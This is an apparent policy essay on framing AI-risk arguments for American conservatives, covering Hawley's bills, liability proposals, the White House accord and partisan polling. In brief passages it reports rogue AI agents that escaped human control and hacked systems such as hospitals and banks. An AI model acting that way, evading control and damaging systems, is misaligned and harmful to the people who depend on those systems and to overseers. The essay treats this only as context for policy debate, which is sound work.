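MIRI, an institute that works on catastrophic risks from AI, welcomes the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) as an exciting step with a few small flaws. The bill has at least two weaknesses. Its definition of loss of control covers any behaviour that goes against a system's instructions, so a chatbot that ignored a request to be brief would qualify, and alarming cases could get lost among trivial ones. The bill also does not stop companies from training a dangerous system or running it on their own computers. It only bars them from releasing a system without taking part in the evaluation programme, and a system could escape before it is released.

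The hacking incidents of 2026 moved Hawley further. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that he and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and that swarms of rogue agents had removed any lingering doubt about the damage they could do. At the hearing he chaired on 30 September, Hawley argued that an AI agent is a product and that whoever makes it recklessly should answer for the harm, such as crashing a hospital's emergency room or shutting down a bank. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that he and the Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking.

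### Whether regulation enlarges the state and protects incumbents

Conservatives who distrust power usually distrust government power first, as the argument over prisons showed. They have reason to worry about some of these proposals. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let federal officials demand the inner workings of the country's most powerful AI systems, and it asks them to draw up options for handling superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". A government that owned the only superintelligence would hold the most concentrated power in history. In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

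Hawley's bill would require AI developers to take part in a federal programme and supply information, but it sets no standard that a model must pass, and the programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) therefore overstated the bill when it described it as requiring federal "testing and approval" before a company could release a model. The magazine was right that the bill moves towards federal approval, though, since the bill also requires officials to recommend licensing requirements within a year.

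Other conservatives say that regulation would help the companies that populists dislike. Star Parker writes in The Patriot Post's *GOP Attempts to Slow Pace of AI and Data Center Overreaction* (2026) that her years in Washington have taught her to distrust big companies that ask to be regulated. She cites Will Thibeau, a former executive at the software company Palantir, who argues that small start-ups could not afford to follow the rules Anthropic and OpenAI want, which would make the two firms an entrenched "duopoly". Vance said the companies' requests felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

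The economics behind this is sound, because a rule that costs every developer $10 million a year would barely affect a giant company but would put a firm with ten employees out of business. Lawmakers can avoid much of the problem by exempting small systems, as the threshold in Hawley's bill is meant to do, though smaller firms will cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. Trump made the opposite complaint. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever before called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The two complaints are hard to reconcile, because a rule that bankrupted the leading companies would not secure their lead.

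If self-interest discredits the companies that ask for rules, it also discredits those that resist them. Parker quotes Jensen Huang's worries about government overreach, but Huang heads Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Vance was fairer on this point than most, saying that everybody he knew had told him Amodei was earnest and was not trying to capture the regulators.

He objected that a company which fears its own product should stop building it instead of asking for "one-world governance". He also wanted Anthropic to share its defensive tools with firms that needed protection from its hacking abilities, which is sensible whatever one thinks of regulation. But the advice to stop doesn't address the reason Amodei gave for wanting coordination. If one company stops alone, its customers go to a rival that carries on, and the same danger arrives slightly later. Conservatives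 oppose a pause by the United States alone for the same reason. The reasoning applies equally to companies, but companies, unlike nations, have a government above them that can make them all stop at once.

### Caution about changes nobody can undo

Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician whom many conservatives regard as the founder of their tradition, attacked the French revolutionaries for tearing up institutions that had taken centuries to grow. He described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born. The American Mind's *A Conservative Approach to AGI*, an essay in a journal of the conservative Claremont Institute, applies this to AI that can match people at any task:

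1. Each generation holds its institutions in trust, so it should not change them irreversibly without very good evidence that the change is safe.
2. Permanent loss of control over AI would be an irreversible change to all of them.
3. So nobody should build AI that might escape control until there is very good evidence that it won't.

The essay doesn't quite draw this conclusion, saying only that responsibility to later generations "could mean" choosing not to build every capability, "especially those which could escape our control". It also applies the American founders' reasoning about government to AI. The founders thought that men need government because they are not angels, and that government needs limits because men run it. The essay argues that machines that learn from people will inherit human faults and so need limits too.

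Of the three secular values, caution fits loss of control best. An appeal to caution focuses on the fact that no later generation could reverse a loss of control, which makes it worse than an ordinary disaster. It also covers a case that the sanctity of life leaves out, in which a machine takes over permanently but keeps everyone alive and comfortable. Burke's argument for caution requires the builders to show that the danger is small, whereas the patriotic argument requires an advocate to show that it is large compared with the danger from China.

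An absolute presumption would have ruled out the printing press, so some evidence of danger has to trigger it. Here that evidence includes the companies' own warnings and the agents that have already escaped human control. The presumption also depends on the premise that existing institutions are worth conserving, which part of the audience rejects. A populist who thinks that elites have captured the universities, the press and the federal agencies may like the idea of AI sweeping them away.

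A conservative can use the same caution to argue against regulation, because federal agencies are easier to create than to abolish and losing a technological lead to China might also be permanent. The risk of losing that lead is a real drawback, and caution alone does not settle which irreversible loss is worse. The point about agencies is weaker, because legislators can repeal a bad law but could not undo a superintelligence. Louisiana reversed its prison reforms within seven years, and Hawley's testing programme would expire automatically.

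### Growth and invention as American strengths

The other reply to Burke is that invention is an American inheritance. Trump wrote that AI and its data centres would drive more growth than oil, gold or the internet. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said Congress should "not smother American innovation". The newsletter Faster, Please! answered Hawley's 2025 speech by recalling his earlier complaint that Americans no longer dreamed of curing diseases and reaching the stars. It notes that American technology firms have since restored the country's ability to send people into space, produced a pandemic vaccine and built AI that may help cure diseases.

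A conservative who is proud of the Moon landing has good reason to be proud of American AI too, and an advocate who treats AI as alien to American life will sound wrong to him. The advocate would do better to accept that pride and ask about one kind of machine. Hawley did this in the speech, pointing out that flight changed the world although nobody may land a plane on a driveway, and that nobody expects to run a nuclear reactor in the basement. The reactor example may misfire, because growth-minded conservatives often cite nuclear power as an industry that regulators stifled. Aviation is the safer comparison, since its strict rules and huge industry developed together.

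### Whether AI safety is a project of the left

Trump called talk of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" on 14 September and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "SICK conspiracy" (Global News, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"*, 2026). *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* (Nicastro, 2026), an article in The American Conservative that treats the danger as urgent, reports that the president's allies quickly settled on beating China as their main reason for opposing restraint and blamed doubts about AI on the effective altruism movement.

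The charge is partly true. The politicians who want the strongest measures are mostly progressives, including Sanders, Casar and Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backed a pause the day after the Pro-Human Assembly. Some people in the movement see conservatives as useful allies. When somebody reposted Hawley's 2025 speech on a forum for effective altruists, a reader commented that alliances with people like him could slow reckless AI development, although Hawley might be less aware of the extinction risk than the typical member.

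But Republicans have also sponsored several of the bills in Congress. Nathaniel Moran of Texas wants AI companies to build in a "kill switch" that a person can operate, and Jay Obernolte of California sponsors the Frontier Act, a broad bill to regulate AI. Elon Musk, who usually opposes regulation, supported Amodei's call for a slower pace. Who supports a warning is weak evidence of whether it is true, but the research on messengers suggests that it affects whether people listen. The charge may therefore do more harm to the warning than any of the arguments about China or growth.

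Conservatives disagree about this in public. WORLD reports that Trump sat next to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the same day that Hawley attacked the AI companies in the 2025 speech it quotes. Vance has said that he sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI, according to the headline of Lotz (2026), but he still opposes most of what the companies' critics propose.

### Which policies each value favours

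A conservative persuaded by an appeal to one of these values may end up supporting a policy the advocate did not want. Bannon's patriotism, for example, led him to support a chip embargo, while Sanders was asking for a treaty. The table matches each value with the policy it most likely fits.

| Policy | National loyalty | Distrust of concentrated power | Caution about irreversible change |
|---|---|---|---|
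| Cutting China off from American chips | Strongly for | Little bearing | For, if the longer lead buys time |
| Outside audits and federal testing | For, if secrets stay safe | For as a check on companies, against as a power for officials | For |
| Liability for harm | Little bearing | For, because courts can apply it without a new agency | Weakly for, because payment comes after the harm |
| An American ban on superintelligence | Against, unless China stops too | Divided | Strongly for |
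| A treaty with China | For only if inspectors can check it | Wary of any international authority | For |

Liability is the easiest of these to defend to a free-market conservative, because it leaves companies free to build what they like and makes them pay for the damage they cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing, said that ordinary state law on injuries could already support many liability claims. He warned that criminal law often requires proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote for human offenders, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was not careless. Hawley's plan requires proof of recklessness, which is a harder standard to meet.

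Liability cannot fully deter a catastrophe, though, because no court would be left to award damages after human extinction, and a disaster well short of that could cost more than any company is worth. Liability works best for the smaller accidents that might come first. Companies that have to pay for a crashed hospital system may become more careful with everything else they build.

Testing before release fits caution better, and testing during development fits it better still. Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the research group Apollo Research, recommended at the same hearing that evaluators work inside AI companies while the companies are developing AI and using it themselves. That would cover systems that Hawley's ban on release does not. It would also put outsiders permanently inside private firms, which a libertarian will dislike whether the government or an auditor employs them.

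A ban is the hardest policy to defend with all three values at once. Townhall's *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), a column on a conservative site, opposes a ban but recommends regulation and security, so someone can oppose a ban and still accept other limits. People who fear federal power could support state laws. Hawley boasted in 2025 that the Senate had defeated a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and he accused the ban's conservative supporters of betraying federalism. The American Mind essay also argues that the smallest authority capable of acting should do so, and it treats the states as laboratories for AI policy. It makes an exception for risks to humanity's existence, which it argues need federal and international coordination.

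The coalition's old quarrels also appear here. Parker closes her column with Ronald Reagan's praise for the free flow of world trade, while Bannon wants to end free trade in chips.

### The Trump administration's actions up to December 2026

On the day he called AI risk a hoax, Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He announced an "AI Force" and said he would appoint a czar to oversee the technology, promising not to "hinder or stifle" the industry. His position fits the patriotic case for racing and the pride in American invention, but it fits very badly with distrust of concentrated power, because it makes everyone's safety depend on the judgment of one man and whoever succeeds him. Bannon's position has the same problem. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told the assembly Congress would take too long and restrictions would "have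 to be executive action".

Two weeks after the posts, on 29 September, Trump met AI executives at the White House, and they signed safety commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies accepted responsibility for developing AI safely and agreed to "layers of controls and audits". Trump called the commitments "morally binding", meaning they were not legally binding. Reuters reported in December that six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

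The accord suits conservatives who want safety without a larger state, because it creates no regulator and does not fine companies that ignore it. That lack of enforcement should not satisfy people who distrust the companies, which also choose and pay their own auditors. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat at Hawley's hearing, doubted that voluntary commitments would be enough. By Burke's standard, the accord is a modest improvement. Auditors may find a danger that a company has missed, but the company does not have to prove its system safe before building it.

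The administration has moved some way from pure competition with China. After a summit in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". According to the Chinese account, both countries should keep AI "always under human control". If Trump believed that loss of control was only a hoax, he would have little reason to discuss guardrails against it with a rival, although he might want them for other reasons, such as preventing an accidental war.

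The talks fit the patriotic argument as long as each side can check what the other does, but so far there is very little to check. Trump gave no details of the guardrails. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the meeting.

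## What surveys and message tests show about conservatives and AI risk

Moral reframing is meant for an audience that tends to oppose the advocate's position. On most questions about AI safety, Republican voters are not such an audience, even though Republican politicians openly disagree about AI.

The polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that majorities in both parties, 54 per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats, thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that the parties differed on other goals, with Republicans putting more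 weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats putting more on the environment.

Other pollsters have asked different questions. Pew Research Center asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited, more concerned, or equally both. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) found almost no difference between the parties on this question. In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly. The Project is a think tank that wants America to stay ahead in AI, so a sponsor's hostility to AI cannot explain the result. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked how risky AI is for society, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from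 AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) asked how serious the risks are.

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, published the *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) gives its results by party.

| View | Pollster and date | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 54% | 76% |
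| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew, June 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup, 2025 | 79% | 88% |
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | Wisconsin, July 2026 | 84% | 85% |
| The risks of AI are "very serious" | YouGov, September 2026 | 29% | 53% |
| Don't build AI until it is controllable | AI Policy Institute (advocacy group), June 2026 | 83% | 84% |

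Republicans and Democrats nearly agree that AI is risky and that people should control it. They disagree much more about how serious the danger is.

Some of the agreement means little, because hardly anyone wants a machine that nobody can control, and a question that mentions no drawback invites people to say yes. But support remains high when pollsters mention one. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, 86 per cent of adults wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent were opposed. Even if every opponent was a Republican, about seven in ten Republicans would not have opposed the standards, assuming that Republicans make up about 30 per cent of adults. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March, found that majorities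 in both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

### China and other countries

Republican politicians usually defend developing AI quickly by pointing to China. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage the risks and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development. Conservatives were more willing than liberals to move fast, but majorities in every group preferred caution. Fox did not tell voters that being careful might mean losing the lead, so some conservatives may have assumed that America could be careful and still win.

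Voters are more divided about working with other governments. Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on regulating AI or act independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, and six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. Republicans also distrust the likely partners. In Pew's March 2025 survey, 81 per cent of Republicans distrusted China to regulate AI effectively, and only a third trusted the European Union.

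This is a problem for the patriotic case for limiting AI, which works best when both countries accept the limit. Republicans who already support safety tests at home do not need a reframed argument for them, but they may need one for a treaty. However, a question about "other countries" is vague, and they might answer differently if told that American inspectors would check Chinese data centres.

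### Belief in extinction depends on the question

In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 voters in late May and early June 2026, only about a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. People can worry about an outcome they consider unlikely, so an advocate who tells a senator that three-quarters of Americans expect AI to kill everyone is misreporting the evidence.

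When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. A warning about loss of control therefore appeals to the less common fear.

Liberals and conservatives have moved apart in how much they worry about AI causing human extinction. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but had hardly changed among conservatives, at 44 per cent. Whatever persuaded liberals over those three years, including the hacking incidents of 2026, did not have the same effect on conservatives.

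In a March 2026 YouGov poll, 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned about technology ending the human race. The question covered any technology, which would include nuclear weapons, so the result is weaker evidence of concern about AI than answers to a question about AI alone would be.

### Signs of a growing party divide

The partisan gap over the speed of AI may be growing faster. YouGov (2026) polled Americans from 29 May to 1 June 2026 and found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Four months later, AP-NORC found 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought so. The 5-point gap in the first poll could be chance, but the 22-point gap in the second is too large for that. However, YouGov surveys volunteers from an online panel and AP-NORC draws a random sample, so some of the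 change may come from the switch of pollster. Between the two polls, Donald Trump called talk of AI destroying humanity a hoax. That might have moved Republicans, but these figures can't show whether it did.

Pew provides a cleaner comparison because it asked similar samples the same questions in 2024 and February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of people with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively and in American companies to develop and use it responsibly.

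| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| Companies | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Donald Trump in 2026. Many people were probably judging the president when they judged the government's ability to regulate AI, and Democrats changed their answers more than Republicans did. Republicans would have been more receptive under Biden to a warning based on distrust of federal power.

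Republicans' growing trust in AI companies is more worrying for advocates. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in the annual Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, the parties viewed AI companies similarly in 2024. By 2026 Democrats had almost no favourable view of them, while 44 per cent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year.

Still, voters do not yet see AI safety as one party's issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans had a small lead. Two weeks later, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), Democrats led by 42 per cent to 29.

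### Officeholders, donors and activists

Politicians may differ by party more than voters do. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) draws on surveys of local policymakers in 2022 and 2023. Republican officials were significantly less supportive of government regulation of AI in general, and of rules to make sure AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. They were also less supportive of retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI and of taxing companies' use of robots. These look like ordinary Republican objections to regulation and spending, which officials could hold without any firm opinion about AI. The surveys are also old, and local officials do not set policy on superintelligence.

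Polls of the public don't measure what donors and activists think. These groups can matter more than voters, as they did when anti-abortion organisations blocked the renewal of PEPFAR. They influence legislators most on issues that voters seldom consider when voting, and AI is still one of those issues. In The Argument's poll, only 6 per cent of voters ranked it among their top two. Quinnipiac found that 71 per cent preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails on AI, but these voters could still vote for an opponent because of taxes or abortion.

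### Randomized tests of messages about AI

Polls cannot show what a message adds to what people already think, but a few experiments have tested messages about AI.

In 2023, after a public call for a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development, YouGov tested whether arguments changed support for the pause. One group read only a plain question about it, a second also read the case for it, and a third read the cases for and against. Support was 58, 61 and 60 per cent respectively. Adding a sentence or two of argument made very little difference, though the wordings did not appeal to different moral values.

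*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment on whether people discount bad news about their own side. Some participants read about Democratic candidates using AI to deceive voters, and others read about Republican candidates doing so. Among the 1,477 participants who strongly preferred the Republicans, 41 per cent agreed that the development and use of powerful AI systems should stop immediately for the time being. This group also leaned slightly towards safety over innovation, at 3.14 on a scale from 1 (safety) to 7 (innovation). So a substantial minority of Republicans was open to a drastic policy as early as 2024, in a study about dishonest campaigning.

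Neither experiment compared a warning about AI catastrophe that appealed to loyalty, authority or sanctity with a control text. The evidence for using these values in warnings about AI therefore still comes from studies of other subjects, mainly the climate megastudies, where appeals to purity and patriotism shifted people's responses by a few points regardless of party.

### What reframing could add when the parties already agree

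If 83 per cent of Republicans already think nobody should build AI that people cannot control, a message can raise that figure by at most 17 points, and the last few people are probably the hardest to persuade. Messages have much more room to raise the priority that voters give to AI. An appeal to a value that people care about deeply might turn a mild opinion into one that affects their vote. The evidence for this is indirect. Moral arguments hardened people's views on hiring algorithms but also made them less willing to compromise, which could be a drawback because a law on AI would need votes from both parties.

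Reframing might also help keep the parties from dividing over AI risk. Republicans' support for same-sex marriage fell by 14 points in three years, which shows how quickly an opinion that seems settled can change. If conservatives hear about AI risk mainly from progressive senators, they may come to see concern about it as a progressive opinion. Republicans who have their own reasons for concern, expressed in their own side's language, may have less cause to abandon it when a party leader tells them to. This is plausible but untested. Campaigners who tell Republicans that they need special arguments also risk suggesting a disagreement that hardly exists.

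### An experiment that would settle the question

A useful experiment would give each person one of five short texts, four of them warnings. The warnings would describe the same danger, cite the same evidence and recommend the same policies, so that they differed only in the value they appealed to.

| Text | Argument |
|---|---|
| Control | A history of neckties |
| Care | An AI that nobody can control could kill our children |
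| Loyalty | A machine that obeys nobody cannot serve America, even if Americans built it |
| Sanctity | Human life is sacred, and no company may gamble with all of it |
| Caution | No later generation could undo a permanent loss of control |

Before reading, participants would say which values matter most to them. The researchers would also vary the speaker, attributing each warning to a conservative pastor, a Democratic senator or no one. The pastor and the senator should be real people who agree with the text attributed to them. If the loyalty text worked only when it came from the pastor, the messenger would matter more than the argument.

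The researchers should ask about both safety tests and a treaty with China that includes inspections. Most Republicans already support safety tests, so the warnings may have little effect there. The treaty is a better test of reframing because many Republicans start out against coordination. The researchers should also ask whether readers accept the premise that links the value to the policy, for example that the treaty would make America safer. Otherwise, if a message fails, they might blame the value it appeals to when readers didn't believe the premise.

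A study should measure more than stated support, because people can agree with a warning and do nothing about it. Participants could rank AI among ten national issues, write a letter that the researchers deliver to their representative, and decide how much of a guaranteed payment to give to a group working on AI safety. They could also choose between two candidates from their own party, one better on AI and the other better on taxes. If participants also rated their support for each policy from 0 to 100, both before and after reading a text, the researchers would need about 18,000 people, half from each party, to detect that the text moved one party two points more than the other. That estimate uses the same arithmetic as earlier. With only a yes-or-no question after the reading, they would need nearly 200,000.

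A month later, the researchers would invite everyone back and pay them enough to return, since only about a quarter did in the larger climate megastudy. A random half would then read Trump's post calling AI risk a hoax before answering the same questions again. If the post lowered concern by 8 points among Republicans who had read about neckties and by 3 among those who had read the loyalty text, the loyalty text would have given its readers some protection against a party cue. If the post lowered concern by 8 points in both groups, advocates would have no reason to expect conservative language to keep Republicans and Democrats from diverging on AI risk.
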